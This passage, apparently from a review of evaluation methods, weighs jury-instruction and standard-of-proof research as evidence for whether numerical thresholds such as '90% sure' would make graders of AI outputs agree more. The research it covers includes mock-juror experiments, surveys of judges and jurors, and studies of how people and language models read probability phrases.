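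Because the jurors' assessments were so scattered, a shared threshold could have raised agreement only slightly. If their thresholds had been centred on the same three percentages with a spread of 1 when no number was stated, and stating the number had reduced the spread to zero, average agreement on this case would have risen from 52.9% to 54.1% under the model. An experiment with small groups could not detect a gain of about one point. Kagehiro and Stanton's data therefore show that most of the disagreement remained, but can't show whether percentages brought the jurors' thresholds together. A number could have helped more on a case further from the threshold, and a set of cases would have shown where it helped.

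*Reasonable Doubt Instructions* (Au, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, tested consistency more directly. Its 704 participants read about an armed robbery and gave a verdict. Their instructions explained reasonable doubt either in the usual legal language or with the 91% figure, and were framed around a presumption of either innocence or guilt. Participants given the number did not understand or apply the standard more consistently.

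Au's experiment had about 350 people under each kind of instruction, which gave it a better chance of detecting a difference than most of the others. It doesn't contradict the finding that percentages make jurors respond to changes in the standard of proof, because Au used only one standard. But it is evidence against a large gain in consistency, at least for the one robbery case Au tested. If that case was also a close one, the experiment could have missed a modest narrowing of thresholds.

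### Adding a percentage to the legal wording

Evaluators who already have a written harm policy would probably add a number to it, as in "clearly unsafe, meaning that you are at least 90% sure". Kagehiro and Stanton's second experiment gives reason to doubt that this would work. Jurors who received both a legal definition and a percentage found for the plaintiff more often under reasonable doubt (39%) than under clear and convincing evidence (34%), even though reasonable doubt is the stricter standard. Kagehiro and Stanton suggested this might have happened because the legal definition came first.

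Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), was more favourable. It reported that percentages had the intended effect on verdicts, both alone and combined with legal wording, but that legal wording alone did not. Kagehiro's explanation is that percentages belong to a scale with known ends. A juror who hears "71%" knows that the standard could have been 51% or 91%, but cannot place "clear and convincing" on a scale in the same way.

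This explanation should apply to a combined instruction too, so it doesn't account for the failure in 1985. The order of the two parts may matter, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance. This evidence doesn't show that a percentage in brackets after "clearly unsafe" will work as well as a percentage alone.

*Determinations of mental retardation*, a University of Alabama thesis, tested percentages on a question that resembles grading more closely. Its 139 undergraduate participants read a transcript and decided whether the defendant met the criteria for intellectual disability, much as graders decide whether a case fits a written definition. Each participant applied either the preponderance standard or the clear and convincing standard, with or without a percentage.

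Both the standard and the presence of a number significantly affected the students' decisions. Both also affected the percentages that students gave when asked what the standards meant, so the students had noticed the numbers, though they may not have used them to decide. The overall effect of adding numbers could mean that they widened the difference in verdicts between the two standards or that they made one verdict more common under both. With four groups of about 35 students, only a large difference between two groups would be distinguishable from chance.

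### Jurors who set the standard aside

Even a precise standard has no effect if people decide on some other basis. In *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, a master's thesis at Saint Mary's University in Canada, Lariviere (2015) tried to make the decision as simple as possible. In the mock case, a company tested a rocket motor with 100 ball bearings, some bought from the defendant and the rest taken from its own stock. One bearing failed and destroyed the motor, but nobody could tell where it came from. All the suppliers had the same reputation and gave the same guarantee.

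Depending on the version a participant read, the defendant had supplied 5, 50, 51 or 95 of the bearings, so the probability that the defendant had supplied the faulty one was 5%, 50%, 51% or 95%. Participants read that a defendant is liable if it is "more likely than not" that the defendant caused the damage. Canadian courts have equated this with a probability of 51% or more, but the instruction contained no number. The correct verdict was "liable" for 51 or 95 bearings and "not liable" for 5 or 50.

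| Bearings from the defendant | Participants | Found the defendant liable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 44.7% |
| 50 | 72 | 54.2% |
| 51 | 94 | 60.6% |
| 95 | 103 | 65.0% |

Only 57.6% of the verdicts were correct. Based on the counts in the table, two participants who had read the same version would have agreed about 52% of the time on average. The bearings left almost no room for different assessments, since a participant only had to divide the number of the defendant's bearings by 100. But participants did not all apply the same rule to the result, and many ignored it.

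Lariviere sorted them by the reasons they gave. Only 90 of the 354, or 25.4%, had used the civil standard. Another 25.4% had demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and 39.5% had relied on the defendant's guarantee, although every supplier had given the same guarantee. Some thought the plaintiff was responsible for using the bearing, and a few wanted the defendant to pay a share in proportion to the number of bearings it supplied.

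Of the 90 participants who used the civil standard, 95.6% gave the correct verdict. None of them found the defendant liable for 50 bearings, but 91.3% did for 51. Of the other 264, 44.7% were correct. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of following the standard, because participants explained their reasoning after giving a verdict. Those who understood the problem were more likely both to answer correctly and to describe the rule. The results still show that some people can apply a threshold to within one percentage point if they accept it and know the probability.

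When Lariviere asked mock jurors how they would have assigned liability if free to choose, only 15.5% preferred the civil standard of "more likely than not". A grader who finds a threshold such as 20% too low may quietly require more certainty, as a quarter of the mock jurors did with the civil standard.

These results also may not apply to graders. Lawyers have long argued about whether statistics alone can justify a verdict against a particular defendant, and some participants may have rejected the evidence rather than the standard. Graders can read the output, so they seldom have to decide from a ratio. The participants were also students who took part for course credit, and Lariviere excluded 286 of the 640 who started, including 189 who said they had not acted as they would in a real trial. Professional graders may take more care, and a manager can correct those who do not.

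Lariviere did not test whether a number in the instruction would have helped, but a later Saint Mary's thesis did. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, examined the effect of stating "more probable than not" as a 51% probability. The participants were 67 law students, and the evidence made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. According to the rest of the thesis's title, "probabilistic evidence still defies correct liability assignment".

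McKinlay's combined instruction contradicts itself when the probability of a claim is 50.01%. The claim is more probable than not, which requires a verdict of "liable" under the verbal standard, but it falls short of the 51% needed under the numerical one. Evaluators could create a similar but larger conflict by adding "at least 90% sure" to a policy that elsewhere tells graders to mark anything "probably harmful" as unsafe.

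Mock jurors in these experiments decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case. This is less of a drawback for predicting graders, because graders usually judge items independently and the evaluators then combine their verdicts by majority vote. But voting helps only if enough of the individual verdicts are right. In Canada, a civil jury of seven may decide by five votes after four hours of deliberation. Lariviere put the chance that seven of the participants would reach a correct verdict under that rule at 23.9%, but this counts only juries in which exactly five are correct. Including those in which six or seven are correct raises the chance to 37%.

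If the seven decided by simple majority, as graders in many evaluations do, they would be right about 66% of the time. Both calculations use the average accuracy over all four versions of the case and assume that jurors vote independently. In the version with 50 bearings, only 33 of 72 participants were correct, and a majority vote of seven such people would be right only about 41% of the time. Majority voting amplifies errors that most graders make, including those caused by misreading an instruction.

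### How far wording alone moves verdicts

The case for numbers would be weaker if better wording had the same effect. *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (White and Cicchini, 2019) tested, with more statistical power, whether the phrase "reasonable doubt" works without an explanation. Conviction rates did not differ significantly between mock jurors given that standard, the preponderance standard and the clear and convincing standard. This agrees with the result for legal wording in Kagehiro and Stanton's first experiment.

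White and Cicchini also describe what they call "the 60/65 rule". Nearly all of their participants either said that less than 60% of the evidence favoured the prosecution and voted "not guilty", or said that more than 65% of it did and voted "guilty". At face value, this means that the jurors already shared a threshold, whichever standard they had been given, and disagreed because they weighed the evidence differently. If so, giving jurors a percentage could move their threshold, which was well below what courts expect for a conviction, but it would do little to make their thresholds more alike.

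However, jurors may have chosen a figure that suited their verdict. In that case, the figures would divide neatly around 60–65% even if the jurors had required very different degrees of certainty. The share of the evidence that favours one side also differs from the probability of guilt, because a single reliable recording of the defendant in another city can outweigh nine pieces of evidence for the prosecution.

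White and Cicchini recommend defining reasonable doubt by comparison with the lower standards of proof instead of with a number. Cicchini does not object to numbers in general, and in *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* describes the preponderance standard as suited to a numerical definition of more than 50%. A comparison would give jurors some of the context that Kagehiro thought percentages provide. A harm policy could make a similar comparison by stating that "clearly unsafe" requires more certainty than "probably unsafe" but less than "certainly unsafe", though these experiments did not test such wording on graders.

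Pi and colleagues go further and say that verbal standards have "no measurable effect whatsoever on jurors", but other experiments by Cicchini and White contradict this. Wisconsin's jury instruction on reasonable doubt ended by telling jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". In *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, a 2017 replication of their earlier study, Cicchini and White found that mock jurors who received this ending convicted significantly more often than those who received a proper instruction on reasonable doubt. They were also nearly twice as likely to believe they could convict despite having a reasonable doubt.

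The wording of an instruction can change verdicts, though not necessarily in the way its drafters intended. Jurors seem not to notice the differences in meaning between the names of the three standards, but they do respond to an instruction to stop looking for doubt, because it gives them a different task. Someone revising a harm policy could similarly change graders' decisions by accident, for instance by adding "look carefully for any sign of danger" without changing the definition of an unsafe output.

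Colorado's old jury instruction described reasonable doubt as the kind that would make reasonable people hesitate in matters important to themselves. In January 2023, a committee of judges released a replacement (Colorado Politics, 2025). It says that proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, and that the prosecution has failed if they think there is "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty.

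*The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* (Lloyd and Langeberg, 2025) compared the new instruction with four others, including some that courts had upheld and some they had struck down, using 896 participants from across the United States. The new instruction produced the highest proportion of guilty verdicts in the sample. Participants who received it were also significantly more confident of the defendant's guilt than those who read the same instruction without the sentence about a "real possibility". More than a third of participants thought that sentence placed some of the burden of proof on the defence.

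The threshold model treats a grader's assessment and threshold as separate quantities, so an instruction about the standard of proof should change only the threshold. Here it also changed how guilty the defendant seemed, even though the facts were the same. Similarly, a grader who has to be "at least 90% sure" may read an output more sceptically and arrive at a lower credence than they would have under another instruction.

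Defence lawyers soon used the study in court. In *Petitioner's Opening Brief*, Partridge, Kelly and colleagues (2025) asked the Colorado Supreme Court to reverse the convictions of Alexis Teran Sanchez, a driver whose jury had received the 2023 instruction. They argued that the new wording causes jurors to convict at rates comparable to or higher than those under instructions courts had already found unconstitutional. Lloyd and Langeberg are more cautious. They describe the higher conviction rate as a feature of their sample and report statistical significance for the increase in confidence. Their experiment still gives good reason to test an instruction on ordinary readers before using it, because a committee made up entirely of judges had not made the burden of proof clear to a third of the participants.

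### Tribe's objections to numbers in court

Percentages may make jurors responsive, but courts don't use them. The best-known objections to using them come from the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, whose *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) predates Kagehiro and Stanton's experiments. Pi and colleagues answer several of these objections.

Tribe feared that a probabilistic standard would encourage lawyers to present statistics that jurors could not handle. Pi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prosecutor who shows that killers are slightly more likely than other people to be left-handed, and that the defendant is left-handed. A juror who doesn't understand how little this proves might convict because of it. They reply that statistical evidence has become common in criminal trials even without a numerical standard of proof. Courts can have experts explain what such figures mean, or could exclude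 the figures and still state the standard as a percentage. In some experiments on statistical reasoning, jurors adjusted their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, while in others they made systematic errors.

This objection is weaker for graders, who usually have no statistics to misinterpret. They may still learn what share of a model's outputs earlier graders marked unsafe, and give that share too much or too little weight when judging a new item. Leaving the percentage out of the instruction would not prevent this.

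Tribe also worried about the presumption of innocence. Jurors who think in probabilities need a starting estimate of guilt before they hear the evidence, and an explicit estimate seems to treat the defendant as already partly guilty. Pi and colleagues answer that jurors behave as if they had a starting estimate whether or not anyone mentions probability, and that making it explicit would let a court tell them to start low and to disregard the defendant's race or religion. Their argument that jurors already have starting estimates is convincing, but they assume that jurors would change those estimates when told to. Kagehiro and Stanton tested percentages as thresholds but did not test instructions about starting estimates.

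Tribe's deepest objection is moral. He argues that courts show respect for defendants by insisting on as much certainty as they can reasonably get, and that a court using a 91% standard would be announcing its willingness to convict people who have a 9% chance of being innocent. Pi and colleagues reply that "reasonable doubt" replaced an older standard under which any doubt at all was enough to acquit, so the phrase has always allowed for some error. They add that few defendants would mind the indignity of a numerical standard if it improved their chances of acquittal.

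The experiments support that last claim only for the strictest standard. In Kagehiro and Stanton's first experiment, replacing the legal definition of reasonable doubt with 91% reduced verdicts against the defendant from 43% to 31%, but replacing the definition of preponderance with 51% raised them from 31% to 66%. Whether replacing a definition with a number helps the defendant therefore depends on the number chosen and on how jurors had interpreted the definition.

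Evaluators face a milder version of the moral objection. A policy that graders must be "at least 90% sure" of a violation before failing an output explicitly requires them to pass one that they think is 85% likely to break the rules, and a developer may not want to publish such a policy. Graders who are told to fail only outputs that "clearly" break the rules may also pass some that they think probably do, but neither they nor the readers of the score are told how high the probability must be for an output to fail.

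## Surveys and measurements of the thresholds people hold

Some researchers ask people to translate a standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability, because mock jurors' verdicts don't show how far their thresholds differ. Others vary the strength of the evidence and infer from people's choices how strong it has to be. A numerical threshold could remove more disagreement when people's thresholds vary widely under a verbal standard.

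### Judges, jurors and students

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked judges, jurors and students how likely it would have to be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. The judges answered by post. The jurors, on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and the students, taking sociology classes, answered after hearing a recorded murder trial and discussing it in small groups. Everyone used a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, which the table converts to percentages.

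| Probability required to convict | Judges (347) | Jurors (69) | Students (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | under 1% | 16% | 6% |
| 55–75% | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| 80–85% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| 90–95% | 32% | 17% | 43% |
| 100% | 31% | 36% | 34% |

Simon and Mahan found similar median thresholds for conviction among judges (88%), jurors (86%) and students (91%). But people within each group differed widely. Almost a third of the judges required complete certainty, and a similar share would have convicted at 80% or less.

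Suppose everyone thinks a defendant is 85% likely to be guilty and votes according to the threshold they gave. Then 37% of the judges would convict, and two judges picked at random would agree 53% of the time. Two jurors would agree 50% of the time, and two students 65%. They would disagree only because their thresholds differ, so a stated percentage that everyone followed would remove the disagreement.

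Some of those who answered 100% probably didn't mean it literally, since a juror who held to that standard would almost never convict. Solicitors Journal's *How sure is sure?* describes a later poll of 158 expert witnesses, in which 43 chose 99% and only 17 chose 100%. The pollster suspected that his own criticism of the justice system had pushed their answers up. Even so, 12 of the witnesses would have convicted at 50% or 51%.

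On the scale of the threshold model, a threshold spread of about 1 reproduces the jurors' answers up to 90% but predicts too few people who want more than 95%. An assessment spread of 1.45 fitted Kagehiro and Stanton's verdict rates. The two figures come from different people and cases, but they suggest that lay people's thresholds vary a good deal, though somewhat less than their assessments.

The groups disagreed more about "preponderance of the evidence", the civil standard. About three-quarters of the judges put it at 55% or 60%, while half of the jurors put it at 80% or more. The judges' median guess of what juries would say was 55%, but the jurors' median was 75%. More than 90% of the judges had opposed basing verdicts on jurors' probability estimates, partly because they believed jurors already understood the standards as intended. People who write harm policies could easily make the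 same mistake by assuming that graders understand "clearly" as intended.

A court later underestimated how much judges differ. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) recounts a robbery case in which the only evidence against a juvenile was a witness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding of guilt, relying partly on Simon and Mahan's survey. It stated that very few judges, if any, would accept an 80% probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that all of them would reject 70%. But 31% of the judges in the survey had set their threshold at 80% or lower, and 8% had set it at 70% or lower.

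### Six standards on one scale

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* also reports a new survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who filled in questionnaires at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. They translated six legal standards into percentages.

| Standard | Typical use | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | Stopping and frisking someone | 42.1% | 22.5 |
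| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some civil questions | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

Judges' answers varied widely around the averages. For reasonable articulable suspicion, the answers fell in every ten-point band from 0–10% to 91–100%. For clear and convincing evidence, the standard whose name is closest to "clearly unsafe", 53% of the judges chose a figure from 71% to 80%, 22% chose a figure in the sixties, and 12% chose a figure in the eighties. For reasonable doubt, 13% answered between 71% and 80%, 42% between 81% and 90%, and 44% above 90%.

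The judges' answers varied least for preponderance, with 81% falling between 51% and 60%. Lawyers commonly explain this standard as "more than 50%", so most of the judges probably already had a number in mind. This suggests that a shared number makes people's thresholds more similar, though the judges also shared a legal education. Jurors in the earlier survey had neither a shared number nor a legal education, and their answers varied much more.

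Training may therefore produce much of the gain in agreement that a percentage would. Judging by the shares who answered 80% or less and 90% or less, these judges had a threshold spread of about 0.4 for reasonable doubt on the model's scale, compared with about 1 for the 1971 jurors. For an item one unit above the average threshold, with an assessment spread of 1, reducing the threshold spread from 1 to 0.4 would raise agreement from 63.5% to 71%, and reducing it to zero would add only about two more points. If experienced graders already agree on what "clearly" means as closely as judges agree on reasonable doubt, giving them a percentage would improve agreement only slightly.

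### Reasonable doubt as a fuzzy concept

A single figure may misdescribe someone who has no exact threshold. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, 2015) treats proof beyond reasonable doubt as a fuzzy concept that different probabilities fit to different degrees. The researchers gave people 21 percentages, from 0% to 100% in steps of five, and asked how well each could replace the legal phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely". The percentage that fits best is the person's peak, and the range of percentages that fit at least partly is the width. In their example, a juror thinks that 90% fits perfectly, 51% to 89% fit to some degree, and nothing else fits, so the peak is 90% and the width is about 40 points.

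The 200 participants were eligible for jury service and worked for a pharmaceutical company in the UK. Fifty of them read each of four definitions of reasonable doubt. US courts use versions of two of these:

- proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in important affairs
- doubt that would make a reasonable person hesitate to act in such affairs

The other two definitions swapped the verbs, to separate the effect of "proof" and "doubt" from that of "willing" and "hesitate". Everyone gave a single percentage, but only people who read a court definition did the full set of ratings.

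Under the definition with "proof" and "willing", the single percentages averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 8, and the peaks averaged 95%. Under the definition with "doubt" and "hesitate", the single percentages averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 28, and the peaks averaged 79%. The widths were considerable under both definitions but larger under "doubt" and "hesitate", so individuals were less definite about what that definition meant. They also differed more from one another, as the larger standard deviation shows.

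Dhami and colleagues conclude that the word "doubt" lowers the standard and would lead to more false convictions. However, they changed the question along with the definition, asking some people how much proof would make them willing to convict and others how much doubt would make them hesitate. Someone who needs 90% certainty would hesitate at anything over 10% doubt, and could answer either "10%" or "90%" depending on how they read the question. The low averages and the wide scatter could both come from people reporting amounts of doubt. The experiment is better evidence that people can disagree about what a percentage measures than that the courts' "doubt" wording makes jurors willing to convict on less proof.

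The width of each person's interpretation matters even if everyone's has the same peak. A grader who thinks anything from 60% to 95% could count as "clearly" may apply a different threshold from one day to the next, which reduces both the stability of their grades and their agreement with colleagues. Dhami and colleagues suggest that this flexibility could help a jury reach consensus, but graders who work alone don't benefit from it. A numerical threshold could make their grading more consistent if they can keep to it.

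The wording of a standard can also reduce differences in how people interpret it. *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics* (Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan, 2017) compared leaving reasonable doubt undefined with telling people they must be "sure" or "firmly convinced" of guilt. People differed less in their interpretations when told to be "sure" than when given no definition. "Firmly convinced" improved their understanding of the standard, but neither wording made them more confident in applying it.

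Judges in England and Wales tell juries to convict only if they are sure. *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) analysed questionnaires from 1,152 people eligible for jury service there. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026), 76% believed they had to be "absolutely certain", while 10% thought "probable" was enough. About half thought that any doubt at all required an acquittal, and only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability required and the kind of doubt that matters. The word "sure" may bring people's thresholds closer together, but at a level the courts did not intend.

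### Do people bend the standard to fit the verdict?

A vague standard might let people decide first and then interpret the standard to fit. A grader could choose a weak reading of "clearly" to justify failing an output, or a strong reading to justify passing it. A numerical threshold would remove that freedom. In *Adjusting Legal Standards*, Lavie, Ganor and Feldman tested whether people interpret vague standards this way.

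They first asked 183 members of the Israeli public what three civil standards meant, without giving them a case. On average, people put "more probable than not" at 81%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, though in theory it means just over 50%. They put both standards for letting a suit go ahead, that the claim is "plausible on its face" and that it is not frivolous, at 68%. Lawyers gave lower figures, about 65% for "more probable than not" and 50% for the other two. Neither group seems to have distinguished between "plausible" and "not frivolous", so if a policy uses several such words, readers may not notice the differences its writers intended.

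Other participants then decided a case about either an elderly man's alleged fall in a nursing home or a buyer who said he had been promised a covered parking space. Some first had to decide, on little information, whether to dismiss the suit. A week later, participants saw more evidence and gave a final verdict under the standard "more probable than not". After each decision, they reported what percentage they took the standard to mean and how strong they thought the plaintiff's case was.

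| Decision | Participants | Standard they reported | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the suit go ahead | 189 | 55% | 65% |
| Dismissed it | 28 | 64% | 41% |
| Found for the plaintiff | 236 | 79% | 76% |
| Found against the plaintiff | 115 | 73% | 35% |

At the early stage, people who let the suit go ahead reported a standard of 55%, well below the 68% that people had given without a case. They may have lowered the standard to fit their decision, or people with low standards may be more likely to let a suit proceed. Lavie and colleagues favour the first explanation but can't rule out the second, because nobody stated a threshold before deciding.

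When participants gave their final verdicts, they did not shift their reported standards to fit those verdicts. People who found for the plaintiff reported a standard close to the 81% baseline, and those who found against the plaintiff reported a lower one, which made their own verdict harder to justify. Lavie and colleagues suggest that some people lowered the standard to convince themselves that the plaintiff would have lost anyway. Opinions about the strength of the case did move further apart, with the gap between the two sides growing from 24 points at the early stage to 41 at the end. If graders behave similarly, there would be little shifting of the threshold for a fixed percentage to prevent, and graders could still talk themselves into a higher or lower credence.

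### Thresholds inferred from choices

Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, inferred thresholds from yes-or-no decisions. In their first experiment, 5,468 people each read one short story and made one decision. In a legal story, investigators might link the evidence to a man with 80% probability, and the reader had to decide whether he had committed the crime. Other stories dealt with medicine, science or finance. The probability varied between 20% and 100%, and people received either no standard, the preponderance standard or the reasonable doubt standard.

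In a second experiment, 72 people watched dots moving on a screen and decided whether some of them were moving together. Each person made 180 decisions under one of the three instructions. In both experiments, Hartsough and colleagues plotted the share of "yes" answers against the strength of the evidence and defined the threshold as the point where the curve crosses 50%. For the stories, they measured strength by the participants' own estimates.

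| Instruction | Legal stories | Other stories | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 55% | 36% | 52% |
| Preponderance | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Reasonable doubt | 83% | 66% | 71% |

People set a higher threshold for the stricter of the two legal standards in every setting, but the thresholds varied heavily with the setting. They took "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean 83% in a legal story and 66% in a medical, scientific or financial one. The threshold that jurors apply to a verbal standard is therefore a poor guide to the threshold graders would apply to the same words.

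Each person in the first experiment decided only once, so its thresholds describe groups, not individuals. The steepness of the curve still gives some evidence of how much individual thresholds vary. If people follow their thresholds, the share who say "yes" at a given credence is the share whose threshold is at or below it, so similar thresholds produce a steep curve. The curves for the stories were steepest under the preponderance standard, whose wording comes closest to stating a number. This could mean that "more likely than not" gave people a common threshold, but erratic choices also flatten a curve, and a third experiment found no clear differences in steepness.

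In the third experiment, people read what would happen to the person in the story after a "yes", such as losing $10,000 or $100,000, or spending one year or ten years in prison. Under decision theory, the threshold should rise with the harm a false alarm does, but people's thresholds barely moved, even though other people clearly rated the larger harms as more severe. The legal threshold for a $10,000 penalty was higher than the thresholds for $100,000 costs in other fields. Graders who are told how bad each kind of mistake is may therefore still not arrive at the right threshold, and the people who write the policy may have to work it out for them.

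Simon and Mahan's jurors did seem to care about what was at stake. The median certainty they required was 95% for murder but only 75% for petty larceny. However, they rated 14 crimes on one list, which made the crimes easy to compare, while people in the cost experiment saw only one cost for a given story. Graders normally judge one item at a time, so the cost experiment is closer to their situation.

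### Why stated and inferred thresholds differ

Lay people in the surveys put the preponderance standard at 75% to 81%, yet applied it at about 61% in Hartsough and colleagues' legal stories. Part of the gap may come from differences in the people and cases, but Lavie and colleagues' experiment suggests that people also don't follow the thresholds they state. Participants who found for the plaintiff rated the case at 76% on average and the standard at 79%, so at least some of them must have accepted a case that fell short of their own standard.

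Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, compared three ways of measuring a person's threshold for reasonable doubt: a direct rating, a calculation from decision theory, and the fuzzy-concept method. The results differed significantly and were uncorrelated, so people with a high threshold on one measure did not tend to have a high one on another. This makes it hard to treat any of the three as measuring a fixed threshold that a person holds. Survey figures may exaggerate how much the thresholds that affect verdicts vary, because the figures also reflect differences in how people use a percentage scale.

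An inferred threshold is closer to what matters for grading because it comes from decisions, but other influences can affect it. In the original legal stories, readers were told the probability that the evidence came from Mark and asked whether he had committed the crime. A reader who accepted the match but imagined an innocent explanation would say "no" and seem to have a high threshold. When Hartsough and colleagues reworded the stories so that the probability referred directly to the crime, the thresholds fell, though not enough to explain the whole difference between legal and other stories.

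Asking for a probability may also change the decision. Simon and Mahan had half of their jurors and students vote before estimating the probability of guilt, and the other half estimate before voting. Among jurors, 51% of those who voted first chose guilty, compared with 38% of those who estimated first. Among students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Simon and Mahan thought that estimating made people more cautious. With groups this small, either difference could be due to chance, but an evaluator who starts asking graders for percentages should check whether the share of "unsafe" verdicts falls.

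### How clear is "clear"?

American judges have long had to apply the word "clear" without a definition. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a court had to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute if it found the statute ambiguous, but applied the statute's meaning itself if it found it clear. Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, objected that no settled test separates clear statutes from ambiguous ones. Law and Religion Forum's *Implications of the Umpire Analogy in Judge Kavanaugh’s Scholarly Writing* (2018) divides his objection into two problems: how clear a text must be to count as clear (50%, 80% or something else), and how a judge knows how clear a particular text is. These correspond to the threshold and the assessment in the threshold model.

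Kavanaugh thought that the threshold for calling a statute ambiguous could by itself decide cases. In a passage quoted in *Kavanaugh* (Blackman, 2016), he wrote that judges sometimes reach different results even though they may agree on the best reading of a statute. In his example, a dispute over health insurance subsidies, two judges on his court thought the phrase "established by the state" was unambiguous and a third did not. This is one judge's impression of his colleagues, and the three may also have disagreed about what the phrase meant.

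He proposed making less depend on whether a text is clear, rather than defining "clear" as a percentage. The Supreme Court has since moved in that direction. In *Loper Bright*, as the Cato Institute's *Best Meaning Interpretation* describes, it ended *Chevron* deference and told courts to look for the best reading. Evaluators could similarly delete "clearly" and ask graders for whichever verdict is more likely to be right. This is a 50% threshold, so it suits a test only if a false alarm and a miss are about equally bad.

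Deleting "clearly" from "clearly unsafe" also removes an ambiguity, because graders could take the word to refer to their own certainty or to their colleagues' likely verdicts. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) identified the same problem in law in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*. A judge who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it says, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. Farnsworth and colleagues designed a survey to demonstrate this difference, which they describe as "highly consequential as a practical matter".

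## Evidence from professions that attached numbers to words

When a weather forecaster says that rain is "likely", listeners have to guess the probability, and a percentage would tell them. A percentage in a grader's instructions, by contrast, sets a threshold, and the grader still has to estimate the probability. The largest experiments on words and numbers concern the listener's task, so only some of their findings apply to grading.

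### Understanding someone else's probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed set of phrases to express uncertainty. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) tested whether the public reads these phrases as the panel intends. His team collected almost 11,000 responses in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with lower and upper bounds. One group was given the panel's conversion table, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

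In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of readings matched the panel's definitions when the sentence left out the numerical range, and 40% when it included the range. For the most extreme phrases, the share roughly doubled. Including the range also narrowed the spread of values that people attached to each phrase and made readings in different languages more alike.

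This supports putting a number in a harm policy and suggests putting it beside the word it defines. The first group had the definitions too, but in a separate table, which helped less than a range beside the phrase. Defining "clearly" as 90% in a glossary is therefore likely to help less than repeating the figure wherever the word appears. However, even when the sentence contained the range, about 60% of the estimates fell outside it. One of the researchers told reporters that people's opinions influenced their readings. Graders who think a threshold is wrong may similarly resist it.

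Some of the mismatch came from the panel's definitions. In further work, Budescu and other colleagues asked people what the same phrases meant in daily use. They derived new cut-off points from the American answers and used them to rescore the Australian and British readings of the climate sentences. About 40% of those readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Some of this gain is automatic, because the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and a wider range includes more answers. But the gain also shows that a definition works better when it is close to what people already mean. If most graders take "clearly" to mean about 75%, they have to override a habit to follow a policy that defines it as 90%, and evaluators who need a 90% threshold might do better to leave the word out.

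Automated judges read such phrases much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to translate 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in earlier studies. They varied most on "possible", which they put at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people. When the models also had to explain their answers, each model's answers became more stable, but the models differed more from one another. Asking several automated judges for reasons might have the same effects in an evaluation. However, the experiment only tested how the models interpret the words, and none of them had to apply a word to a case.

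Understanding a phrase is also different from acting on it. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that would each pay either 200 pence or nothing. Of these people, 51 saw the chance of winning as a percentage, and the other 149 saw it as one of the climate panel's phrases. Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. A computer made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them.

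| Chance of winning | Phrase | Expected value (pence) | Average price, given the percentage | Average price, given the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| 75% | Likely | 150 | 154 | 140 |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198 | 173 | 163 |

People's translations of the phrases varied, with standard deviations of 11 to 17 percentage points. But when Bodenberger and Thommes compared only people whose translations were close to the intended number, those given a phrase still asked 14 pence less at 50% and 23 pence less at 75%, so misunderstanding did not explain the lower prices. They attribute the difference to a dislike of ambiguity, since a person who reads "likely" as 75% can't be sure the sender meant that. The evidence is not very strong, partly because the group that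 received percentages was small. In the raw comparison, differences as large as those at 50%, 75% and 99% would each arise by chance 7% to 10% of the time if the wording had no effect.

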